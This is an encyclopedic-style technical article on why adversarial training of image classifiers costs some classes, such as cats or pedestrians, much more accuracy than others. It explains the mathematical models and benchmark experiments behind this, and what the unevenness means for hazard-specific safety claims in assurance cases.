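# Uneven accuracy losses across classes under adversarial training, and safety claims made hazard by hazard

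## Adversarial training, accuracy by class and safety claims

Adversarial training makes an image classifier, or a detector that locates objects in a scene, harder to fool by training it on images that an attack has altered slightly to make the model err. It protects against attacks of that kind, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and some classes of object lose far more accuracy than others. This unevenness matters little for many uses, but it matters a great deal when the class that loses the most accuracy is pedestrians or malignant skin lesions. A claim about average accuracy can then stay true while the system becomes more dangerous.

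### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. They called these altered images *adversarial examples*. An optimisation procedure searches for the smallest change that moves the image into a chosen wrong class. In one demonstration, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Images altered to fool one network often fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that no model yet resisted such changes while keeping the best accuracy on clean inputs.

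Adversarial training owes its standard form to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its true label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label, and δ is the perturbation the attacker adds. The perturbation radius ε limits the size of δ. Most work on images measures that size by the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), so ε = 8/255 allows the attacker to shift every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attack is the inner maximisation and training is the outer minimisation.

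Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the radius. For each pixel, it computes whether a brighter or darker value would raise the loss, then moves the pixel by a small amount α in that direction. If the result lies outside the radius, the projection Π brings it back to the nearest permitted image. After a few such steps, the training procedure updates the parameters as usual, using the altered image with its original label. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from a very large number of random points and found that it reached nearly the same loss each time. They therefore treated it as a stand-in for any attack that relies on gradients,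 a conjecture that is well supported by experiments but not proven. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, that accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

A widely used variant, TRADES, makes that price adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began from the observation that a model can fail on an attacked image for either of two reasons. It may misclassify the image even without an attack. Or it may classify the image correctly, but the image lies so near the decision boundary, the border between inputs that receive different labels, that a permitted perturbation can carry it across. The two cases do not overlap, so

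$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second measures how far the model's output probabilities f(x) shift under the worst permitted perturbation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Raising β reduces boundary error but increases clean error.

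Zhang and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with an extreme example. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between negative and positive over strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no clean errors, but an attacker can flip every answer because no point is further than ε from a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary to cross, so its error is 50% with or without an attack. This constant classifier has the lower robust error, but its 50% accuracy is the average of 100% on positives and 0% on negatives. Real networks can fail in a similar way. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks came to predict the same class for every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

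### The accuracy measures

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly; many papers call it standard or natural accuracy. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so it depends on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a classifier for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, with a clean accuracy of 79.1%. The classifier's robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 is 55.6% under PGD with 100 steps and 53.1% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. A measured robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper bound, since an untried attack might succeed on more images.

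*Class-wise accuracy* is accuracy on only the inputs whose true label is a given class. Medical and detection papers call this the recall, or sensitivity, for that class, meaning the share of real instances that the model finds. It does not count false alarms, so a model that labelled every image "pedestrian" would have perfect recall for pedestrians. *Worst-class accuracy* is the lowest of the class-wise accuracies, and the *accuracy disparity* is the gap in clean accuracy between classes. For detectors, researchers usually report *average precision* (AP), a score for one class that summarises precision (the share of detections that are correct) over all levels of recall. The mean of AP over the classes is mAP.

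A simple identity connects the overall figure with the class-wise ones. If class k makes up a share p_k of the test set and the model's accuracy on it is a_k, overall accuracy A is

$$A = \sum_k p_k\, a_k, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta A = \sum_k p_k\, \Delta a_k.$$

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 images in a test set, or 3%, show pedestrians, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on pedestrians from 90% to 80% without affecting any other class. Overall accuracy falls by 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 points, which most readers of a results table would overlook, but the number of missed pedestrians doubles from 30 to 60. If the other classes each gained about 0.31 points, overall accuracy would not change.

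The same arithmetic applies to robust accuracy, and to benchmarks in which every class has the same number of images. With ten equal classes, a loss of 10 points in one class lowers the average by 1 point; with a thousand, it lowers the average by 0.01. Whoever assembled the test set also determined each class's share of it, which may not match how often the class occurs in use and does not reflect how much harm an error in that class would do. For detectors, mAP gives each class equal weight however rare it is, but with many classes a large loss in one still barely changes the mean.

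### Hazards, assurance cases and safety claims

Safety engineers start from harm and work backwards to the components that could contribute to it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a *hazard* as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident when combined with the worst conditions in the environment. An accident here is any unwanted event that causes a loss of life, property or something else of value. A car that does not brake for a person in the road is in a hazardous state. A classifier that mislabels one video frame may or may not put the car in that state, depending on the next frames, the other sensors and the driver. Because a model error is not itself a hazard, someone has to trace how one could lead to the other.

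An *assurance case* is a document that sets out the reasons to believe a claim about a system. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard on the subject, requires an argument that leads from tangible evidence to a claim within a stated context, in a form that others can audit. A *safety case* is an assurance case about safety, and engineers write similar cases for security or reliability. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, says that authors should justify any difference between the conditions under which they gathered the evidence and the conditions that the claim covers, and should look for counter-evidence. Specialists call a reason to doubt a claim or its evidence a *defeater*, and a sound case has to answer the defeaters that a competent critic would raise. A loss of recall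 in one critical class is a natural defeater for a case that rests on overall accuracy.

A *safety claim* is the statement that such a case supports. "The model is 94% accurate" is a measurement, and it bears on safety only with further argument. A *hazard-specific claim* covers only the model errors that can contribute to one named hazard, under stated conditions. For the braking hazard, it might concern the recall of pedestrians on or near a crossing at a distance of 50 metres, a situation that *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses as an example. The relevant inputs are often a *slice*, a subset of a class defined by some condition, such as distant pedestrians at night. The identity above also applies within a class, so a model can have good accuracy on a class and still do poorly on the slice where the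 danger lies.

Two engineers can correctly report different accuracies for the same model. A safety engineer is mostly concerned with harm in normal operation, where nobody tampers with the images, and will look at clean accuracy. A security engineer will look at robust accuracy, which assumes an adversary who picks the worst permitted input. For the ImageNet classifier above, the safety engineer would report 79.1% and the security engineer 53.1%. The international standard allows for this, since a system may have several assurance cases for different audiences.

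A decision made for the security case changes the evidence in the safety case. A security team that introduces adversarial training can point to a large gain in robust accuracy, while the safety case may still use clean accuracy figures from before the change. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that no organisation can maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness, and that each has to set its own priorities. Published figures are of limited use in making that decision. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that papers on robust models almost always give clean and robust accuracy but rarely the accuracy of a comparable model without adversarial training. Bunzel supplied the missing baselines, approximating about half of them from a related architecture, and found a mean accuracy loss of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the benchmark. These averages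 do not show the loss for each class.

### How researchers noticed the uneven effect

Until 2020, papers on adversarial training mainly reported results for all classes combined. In June 2020, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues asked in *Fairness Through Robustness* whether some parts of a dataset lie closer to a model's decision boundary than others, which would make them easier to attack. They found this in almost every case they examined, both for object classes and for race and gender groups in photographs of faces. They studied models with ordinary training, so their results are evidence of uneven vulnerability but do not directly show what adversarial training does.

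Two reports in October 2020 made that connection. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, wrote down their protocol before running the main experiments, then compared classes across many datasets and network designs. They warned that average figures may give "a false sense of robustness" if the weak class is a critical one, such as humans in autonomous driving. The published version of the other report, *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), named the problem *robust fairness* and made a similar point about a traffic-sign recogniser that performs well overall but badly on a few signs. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, then found gaps in robust accuracy between classes on all six benchmarks they tried. Much the same classes were weak whichever attack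 or defence they used, which suggests that the data play a large part. *GF-Score* (2026) lists many of the training methods since developed to reduce these gaps.

Early reports disagree about whether the disparity also exists in ordinarily trained models. Xu and colleagues described it as slight or absent there, whereas Benz and colleagues found it in those models too and found that adversarial training increased it. Later evidence favours Benz and colleagues. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model classifies 91.4% of automobiles correctly but only 62.5% of cats, despite equal numbers of training images. That model's average is only about 78%, though, and some of its unevenness may simply accompany a low average. Adversarial training also lowers the average, so the same may be true of some of the unevenness in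 adversarially trained models.

"Fairness" in this literature means evenness across classes, which are not necessarily groups of people. Xu and colleagues require both the clean error and the robust error to be about the same whatever the true label. A safety engineer needs sufficiently high accuracy on the classes that can contribute to a hazard, and the two conditions are neither necessary for this nor enough to guarantee it. A model with 60% accuracy on every class would meet the clean-error condition but be unfit to drive a car. A model that finds nearly all pedestrians but confuses cats with dogs would fail that condition and might still be acceptable.

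It is not yet clear how much adversarial training itself causes the uneven losses, beyond what the data and a lower average accuracy would produce anyway. Anyone who has to sign a safety case also faces the more practical question of what evidence a claim about one hazard needs once the model behind it has been adversarially trained.

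## Mathematical models of why some classes lose more

In experiments on real images, researchers cannot easily separate the effect of adversarial training from the effects of the data or of a lower average accuracy. They can separate these effects in a mathematical model, because they choose the data and can calculate the best possible classifiers exactly. Most of these models have two classes, and the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The classifier is *linear*, meaning it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. Real images are not Gaussian and modern networks are not linear, so each model offers only a possible explanation, which researchers have to test against real data.

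Linear classifiers suit this purpose because the worst attack on them is easy to find. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε and wants to lower the score should lower every feature with a positive weight and raise every feature with a negative weight, each by ε. This lowers the score by the same amount for every input, so this attack has the same effect on a linear classifier as moving the centres of the two classes closer together. The *robust classifier* is the linear classifier with the fewest errors under the worst attack, and the *ordinary classifier* is the one with the fewest errors on clean inputs. Both are ideals that assume unlimited data and perfect training.

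### Classes that differ in spread

Xu and colleagues studied two equally common classes, one more spread out than the other, with d features per input. The hard class is centred at (η, …, η) and has a standard deviation of Kσ in every feature, with K greater than 1. The easy class is centred at (−η, …, −η) and has a standard deviation of σ. The radius ε is smaller than η. They proved that the ordinary classifier makes more errors on the hard class than on the easy one, and that the robust classifier makes more clean errors than the ordinary classifier on the hard class but fewer on the easy one.

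Both classifiers give all features equal weight, so they differ only in the threshold. The ordinary classifier switches from "easy" to "hard" when the sum of the features reaches

$$t(\eta) = -\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta + K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}$$

and the robust classifier switches at t(η − ε). The ordinary threshold lies nearer the centre of the easy class, because the hard class is more spread out and needs more room. When the classes are far apart, the threshold divides the distance between the centres roughly in proportion to the two spreads. An attack in effect brings the centres closer, so there is less room to divide and the hard class loses some of its extra share. The boundary moves towards the hard class.

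Xu and colleagues illustrated this with two features, centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 for the hard class and 1 for the easy class, and ε = 0.5. The sum of the features then has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in the hard class, and a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of about 1.41 in the easy class. The formula puts the ordinary threshold at −0.56, which is 2.28 standard deviations from the hard centre and 2.43 from the easy one. The robust threshold is −0.35, and the distances become 2.18 and 2.58. The Gaussian distribution converts these distances into error rates:

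| | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, hard class | 1.12% | 1.48% |
| Clean error, easy class | 0.76% | 0.50% |
| Clean error, average | 0.94% | 0.99% |
| Error under attack, hard class | 3.74% | 4.68% |
| Error under attack, easy class | 4.25% | 3.06% |
| Error under attack, average | 3.99% | 3.87% |

The gap in clean accuracy grows from 0.37 to 0.98 points, while the average changes by only 0.05 points. A lower average therefore cannot explain the wider gap in this model. The hard class also becomes less accurate under attack, so the whole gain in average robustness comes from the easy class.

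The model predicts that the easy class becomes more accurate on clean inputs, but on CIFAR-10 Xu and colleagues found that every class became less accurate. The mismatch arises because every feature in the model is equally informative and strong enough to survive the attack, so the robust classifier discards none of them. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues added many weak features whose means are smaller than ε. An attacker can reverse which class such a feature indicates, so the robust classifier ignores it, even though it helps on clean inputs. With these features added, both classes lose clean accuracy, and the hard class loses more.

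Adding 50 weak features to each input in the worked case, with means of 0.4 in the hard class and −0.4 in the easy class, shows the size of this effect. The ordinary classifier uses all 52 features and misclassifies 0.05% of the hard class and 0.04% of the easy class. The robust classifier uses only the two strong features, so its error rates are 1.48% and 0.50%, as before. This version matches the general pattern on benchmarks, but it still assumes that the hard class is hard because of its spread.

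The restriction to linear classifiers matters more here than in the other models because the best boundary between two Gaussian classes with unequal spreads is curved, and a neural network could learn it. Xu and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network on their two-dimensional data and saw a similar shift towards the hard class, but one simulation does not prove the result for nonlinear classifiers.

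### Classes that differ in size

A different imbalance is the subject of the analysis by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*. Their two classes have the same spread, but one is R times as common as the other. The centres can be anywhere, the features can be correlated, and the attacker's limit can use any of the usual measures of size. The clean error rates have the form

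$$\text{ordinary: } \Phi\!\left(-a \pm \frac{\ln R}{r}\right), \qquad \text{robust: } \Phi\!\left(-a' \pm \frac{\ln R}{s}\right)$$

with a plus sign for the minority class and a minus sign for the majority. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, so a larger value in the brackets means more errors. The numbers a and a′ measure how far apart the classes are in the direction in which each classifier looks. The numbers r and s are the lengths of the two classifiers' weight vectors, on a scale that allows for the spread of the data.

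Hu and colleagues proved that a′ is never larger than a. The ordinary classifier uses the direction that best separates the classes, while the robust classifier usually has to use a different one, which lowers accuracy on both classes. They also proved that s is smaller than r, so the term with ln R is larger for the robust classifier. The larger term raises the error rate of the minority class and lowers that of the majority.

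The shorter weight vector hurts the minority class because a classifier combines the evidence in the input with how common each class is. The weights determine how much the evidence counts. Robust training shrinks the weights because an attacker can tamper with the evidence, but it doesn't change the class frequencies. The frequencies then have relatively more influence, so the classifier assigns more of the ambiguous inputs to the common class.

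If the classes are equally common, ln R is zero and both classes lose the same amount of accuracy. The change of direction can therefore explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy in general, but in this model one class loses more than the other only when the classes differ in size.

#### The link to regularised regression

The shrinking weights have a close parallel in ordinary statistics. *Regularised regression* fits a line to data while penalising large coefficients, which makes the fit less sensitive to noise. Hu and colleagues found that the weights v of the robust classifier satisfy an equation of the same form as the coefficients β of such a regression:

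$$\Sigma v = \Delta - 2\varepsilon\,\partial\|v\|_q, \qquad X^\top X\beta = X^\top Y - N\lambda\,\partial\|\beta\|_q$$

On the left, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within a class and Δ is the difference between the two centres. On the right, X and Y are the regression data, N is the number of data points and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∂ is the gradient of the penalty, extended to points where the penalty has a corner. The equations match when Σ = XᵀX, Δ = XᵀY and ε = Nλ/2, so a larger radius acts like a stronger penalty. When the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, q equals 1 and the penalty is that of the *lasso*, a regression method that shrinks strong coefficients and sets weak ones to zero.

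#### A minority class that loses half its accuracy

Hu and colleagues applied their formulas to data with m = 4 strong features and n = 48 weak ones, all independent with variance 1. The strong features have a mean of η = 1 in the minority class and −1 in the majority class, and the weak features have means of γ = 0.5 and −0.5. The majority class is R = e² ≈ 7.4 times as common as the minority, which makes up about 12% of the data. The radius is ε = 0.75, between γ and η.

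The ordinary weights equal the differences between the centres: 2 for each strong feature and 1 for each weak one. Their vector has a length of √(4 × 4 + 48 × 1) = 8. To get the robust weights, subtract 2ε = 1.5 from each and stop at zero. The strong features keep a weight of 0.5, the weak ones drop out, and the length falls to 1. The imbalance term rises from 2/8 = 0.25 to 2/1 = 2, while the separation falls from a = 4 to a′ = 2. The minority error is therefore Φ(−4 + 0.25), or about 0.01%, for the ordinary classifier, and Φ(−2 + 2), or exactly 50%, for the robust one. The same formulas, with the attack added, give the remaining figures:

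| | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, minority class | 99.99% | 50.0% |
| Clean accuracy, majority class | 99.999% | 99.997% |
| Clean accuracy, overall | 99.998% | 94.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, minority class | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Accuracy under attack, majority class | 15.9% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy under attack, overall | 14.8% | 88.3% |

Most of the loss comes from the shorter weight vector. If only the direction had changed, the minority error would have risen to about 4%. The minority class's accuracy under attack is also the same as before. A security team that looked only at overall accuracy would see it rise from 15% to 88% under attack, with clean accuracy still at 94%. Yet a classifier that always predicted the majority class would score 88.1% with or without an attack.

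Hu and colleagues' result is sensitive to the radius, and they chose a large one. At ε = 0.6, the robust classifier still ignores the weak features, but the minority error is about 23% instead of 50%. They also proved that the extra disparity grows with the imbalance R as long as the minority error stays below 50%.

#### Support and limits from other Gaussian analyses

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reached a similar result for all classifiers, including deep networks. It considers an attacker who can move an input by up to ε in any direction, and proves that the classifier with the lowest robust error is linear and matches an ordinary classifier for data with a larger class imbalance. The logarithm of the class ratio is multiplied by 1/(1 − ε/‖μ‖), where ‖μ‖ is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint.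 When ε is half that distance, a ratio of 4 to 1 has the effect of 16 to 1. In the paper's example, where ‖μ‖ is one standard deviation, this raises the minority class's clean error from about 38% to 65%. A bigger network or more data would not help, because this classifier already has the lowest possible robust error.

With equally common classes, Dobriban and colleagues found no conflict between clean and robust accuracy against this attacker. The result depends on the kind of attack. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) considers an attacker who can change every feature by up to ε. If the features are independent and the classes balanced, the two classifiers coincide only if the means of all informative features have the same size, which must be at least ε. The basic model of Xu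 and colleagues has this symmetry, which is why only its threshold moves and the easy class can gain. Real data almost never have it, so a general loss is normal.

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues also found that a robust classifier's average clean accuracy can be higher with balanced classes than with slightly unbalanced ones. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, does worst on average when the classes are balanced, because it cannot gain by favouring a more common class. In Hu and colleagues' example, the robust classifier's clean error would be 2.3% with equally common classes, but it is 6.0% with the 7.4-to-1 imbalance. Imbalance can therefore also lower the robust classifier's average accuracy when each class is weighted by its frequency, though by much less than it lowers accuracy on the minority class.

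Their results also cast doubt on how much of the accuracy loss in real networks these models explain. For balanced classes and a small radius, the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy grows only with the square of ε and can be negligible. Practical training methods usually lose more. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues also cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that the classes in common image benchmarks are far enough apart for some classifier to be both accurate and robust. If so, much of the loss on those benchmarks comes from limited data or imperfect training, which models of ideal classifiers leave out.

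### How the gap changes with the training radius

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, studied how training against stronger attacks affects the gap. They measured the gap by the variance of robust accuracy across classes, which for two classes is a quarter of the squared gap. Their model is again a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes, but with separate attack radii for training and testing and classes that can differ in spread and frequency. Their Theorem 5.5 states that the variance always grows with the training radius if class −1 is at least as spread out as class +1. In their experiments, average robust accuracy and this variance rose together.

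When the spreads are equal, the mechanism is the one that Hu and colleagues describe. For a single feature with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, the error rates under attack are

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}}}{\sigma} \pm \frac{\sigma\ln R}{D-2\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

with a plus sign for the minority class. The training radius occurs only in the second term, which grows as the radius grows. The minority error therefore rises and the majority error falls, whatever the test radius, and the theorem holds.

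This result depends on class imbalance, although Ma and colleagues do not present it that way. Their formulas contain a positive constant K, which makes one class do better than the other when their spreads are equal. But if the classes are also equally common, they are mirror images of each other and neither can do better, so K can be positive only if one class is more common. This weakens the model as an explanation of their experiments, which used benchmarks with the same number of images in every class.

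The theorem needs a further condition when classes have unequal spreads. The two-dimensional case of Xu and colleagues is a counterexample when the test radius is 0.5. After ordinary training, the easy class has a higher error under attack than the hard class, 4.25% against 3.74%. As the training radius increases, this gap shrinks to zero at about 0.12, and then the hard class has the higher error, so the variance falls before it rises. At a training radius of 0.5, the hard class has an error of 4.68%, against 3.06% for the easy class. On clean test inputs the theorem holds in this case, in line with the result of Xu and colleagues.

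Hu and colleagues objected to a different theorem in the same paper, Theorem 5.7, which states that, with equal spreads, the variance is larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The proof depends on showing that the ratio of the two variances, written as a product that includes an exponential factor, is at least 1. Hu and colleagues reported that one step does not follow from the step before it, and that the final inequality is false when both radii are small.

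Theorem 5.7's conclusion holds despite the objection to its proof, because it also follows from the equal-spread case of Theorem 5.5. Ordinary training is the same as adversarial training with a radius of zero, and the formula above shows that, with equal spreads, the gap grows as the radius increases from zero. The experiments do not depend on the disputed proof.

### Data with extreme values

All the results so far depend on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, whose tails fall off very quickly. Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with *stable distributions*, a family that includes the Gaussian but also distributions with *heavy tails*, in which extreme values are much more common. The general loss of accuracy from a change of direction persists for most of these distributions, but the effect of class imbalance does not, as their results for the Cauchy distribution show. The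 Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails fall off only with the square of the distance from the centre.

If the imbalance is large enough, adversarial training does not change the gap. Hu and colleagues proved that for Cauchy data, when R is at least 2 + 4D², with D now the largest difference between the centres in any one feature, the ordinary and the robust classifier both assign every input to the majority class. Minority accuracy is therefore already zero before adversarial training, so the gap cannot widen. This happens because the evidence a Cauchy input can provide for the minority class has an upper limit, which a large enough imbalance outweighs everywhere, whereas with Gaussian data that evidence can grow without limit as inputs get farther from the majority centre.

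Adversarial training narrows the gap in clean error between the classes if their centres are far apart compared with the imbalance. In an example with a single feature, centres 10 units apart, a scale of 1, a majority class twice as common as the minority, and ε = 2.5, the robust boundary lies closer to the majority centre than the ordinary boundary does. The minority class's clean error falls from 7.6% to 7.0%, the majority's rises from 5.4% to 5.7%, and the gap shrinks from 2.3 to 1.2 points.

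The reversal occurs because the boundary's position depends on the distance between the class centres, D, differently for Cauchy and Gaussian classes. When two Cauchy classes are far apart, the boundary divides D in fixed proportions and gives the majority the larger share. An attack reduces D, so the majority's extra distance shrinks, as the hard class's did in the model of Xu and colleagues. With Gaussian classes of equal spread, the boundary shifts towards the minority by an amount proportional to 1/D, so the shift grows as the centres approach each other.

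A safety engineer therefore cannot infer from class frequencies alone which class will lose more accuracy. That also depends on the tails of the data distribution, which are difficult to estimate for images. Hu and colleagues found that one pair of CIFAR-10 classes behaved more like the heavy-tailed model than the Gaussian one.

### More than two classes

Benchmarks and road scenes have many classes, but there is much less theory for that setting. Hu and colleagues explain that this is because, with three or more classes, the boundaries between classes divide the input space into many-sided cells, and there is generally no formula for the probability that an input falls in a given cell.

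Having more classes also allows a new explanation, because some classes have closer neighbours than others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, varied the distance between the class centres in Xu and colleagues' two-class model. They proved that when the classes are closer, the hard class has a higher error rate and the gap between the two classes' error rates is larger, with or without an attack. An attack has the same effect as a shorter distance. The result also supports Xu and colleagues' version with weak features, since a classifier that ignores those features has to separate classes that are effectively closer together.

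Lee and colleagues compared the two explanations on CIFAR-10. A class's robust accuracy was closely related to its average distance from the other classes, but they saw no relation to its variance. The same cat images formed the hardest class when the other four classes were animals and the easiest when the other four were not. This counts against variance as the main cause of the unevenness, but not against the theorem of Xu and colleagues, which is valid for the data it assumes. However, Lee and colleagues measured distances inside an adversarially trained network, so classes may look close partly because the network confuses them. Their proofs also use a two-class model, so they do not cover the effect of having more neighbours. Two classes are always equally far from each other, so distance in this model can widen a gap created by unequal variances but cannot create one.

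A three-class example from Dobriban and colleagues shows how neighbouring classes can affect a class's accuracy. The classes lie along a line, with centres at −μ, 0 and μ and equal spreads, and they make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The ordinary classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class. Under attack, a classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower overall error, because it has one boundary instead of two, and each boundary exposes inputs of two classes to attack.

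Dobriban and colleagues found that, with three classes, a small change in the data or the radius can make the best robust classifier jump to a quite different one. For example, if the outer centres are at −2 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the best classifier at a radius of 0.35 still keeps the interval for the middle class and identifies about 62% of that class's clean inputs correctly. At 0.36, dropping the middle class gives a lower robust error, and accuracy on that class falls to zero. The classes have nearly equal frequencies and equal spreads, so neither of the earlier explanations accounts for most of this loss. Because the change is so abrupt, a test at one radius may reveal little about a model trained at a slightly larger one.

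For deep networks with any number of classes, there is a guarantee but not yet an explanation. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, proved an upper bound on the *worst-class robust error*, the highest error rate under attack of any class. The bound applies to networks of a standard type, with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. It starts from a table C that records, for each class, what share of its attacked training examples the network assigns to each wrong class. With high probability,

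$$\text{worst-class robust error} \;\le\; \nu\,\|C\|_2 + \text{a generalisation term}.$$

The factor ν depends on the number of classes, and ‖C‖₂ is the table's spectral norm, a measure of its overall size. The generalisation term accounts for the difference between training data and new data. It shrinks as the smallest class gains training examples, and grows with the attack radius and the size of the network's weights. Because it multiplies the squared norms of the weights in every layer, it can be very large for a deep network.

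A bound of this kind limits how badly any class can do, but it does not show which class does worst or why. Jin and colleagues also observed that the class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images did not always have the lowest on the test images. None of the Gaussian models can produce that difference, because they assume unlimited data. Part of the unevenness in real networks may therefore come from differences in how well the model generalises on each class. An engineer who wants to know which class has lost accuracy has to measure it on images the model has not seen.

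## Experiments on image benchmarks

Depending on the mathematical model, adversarial training should most harm the more spread-out class, the rarer class or the class with the closest neighbours. Researchers can test these predictions on benchmark photographs by training the same network design twice on the same images, once normally and once adversarially, and comparing accuracy for each class. Most of these benchmarks have the same number of images in every class, so class frequency cannot explain uneven losses on them.

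### One network design, trained both ways

Xu and colleagues ran this comparison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network common in such experiments, and a radius of 8/255. They listed the two classes with the highest clean error after ordinary training and the two with the lowest:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, adversarial | Increase (points) | Error under attack, adversarial |
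|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 40.8% |

On clean images, the adversarially trained network misclassifies 235 more of every 1,000 cats than the ordinary network does, and 43 more of every 1,000 cars. An attack fools the ordinary network on every image in all four classes. Adversarial training helps each class, but the trained network still classifies only 17% of cats correctly under attack, compared with 66% of cars. Of the four classes, cats lose the most accuracy on clean images and gain the least under attack. Xu and colleagues give a slightly different clean error for cats in their text, 32.8%, which does not affect the pattern. They report similar results for a larger network, for an attack with a different size limit, and for SVHN, a benchmark of house-number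 photographs.

A second comparison on CIFAR-10 comes from Benz, Zhang and colleagues, in *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*. They trained a small network, ResNet-56, and a much larger one, WRN-28-10, also with a radius of 8/255:

| | Average | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, ordinary, clean | 92.8% | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-56, adversarial, clean | 79.8% | 51.9% | 94.0% |
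| ResNet-56, adversarial, under attack | 47.8% | 16.3% | 65.8% |
| WRN-28-10, ordinary, clean | 95.4% | 89.0% | 98.0% |
| WRN-28-10, adversarial, clean | 86.3% | 74.9% | 94.5% |
| WRN-28-10, adversarial, under attack | 43.8% | 17.5% | 68.2% |

In the small network, average clean accuracy falls by 13 points, with a loss of 34 points on the worst class and only 3 on the best. In the large network, the worst class loses only 14 points. Under attack, the two networks do about equally badly on their worst class. A larger network can therefore reduce the problem for the safety engineer while barely changing it for the security engineer.

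### The same classes are weak in most models

In their earlier study, Benz and colleagues asked whether the weak classes depend on the network or on the data. For each model, they recorded how far each class's accuracy was above or below the model's average, then compared these patterns between models using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated. Among ordinarily trained networks of different designs, the similarity was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, above 0.83 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a mild penalty on large weights) made even less difference, with similarities above 0.97.

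The results were less regular on digits. The average similarity was about 0.84 on SVHN, and two networks trained on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, had a similarity of only 0.64. Networks make very few errors on MNIST, so a handful of images can change which digit has the lowest accuracy.

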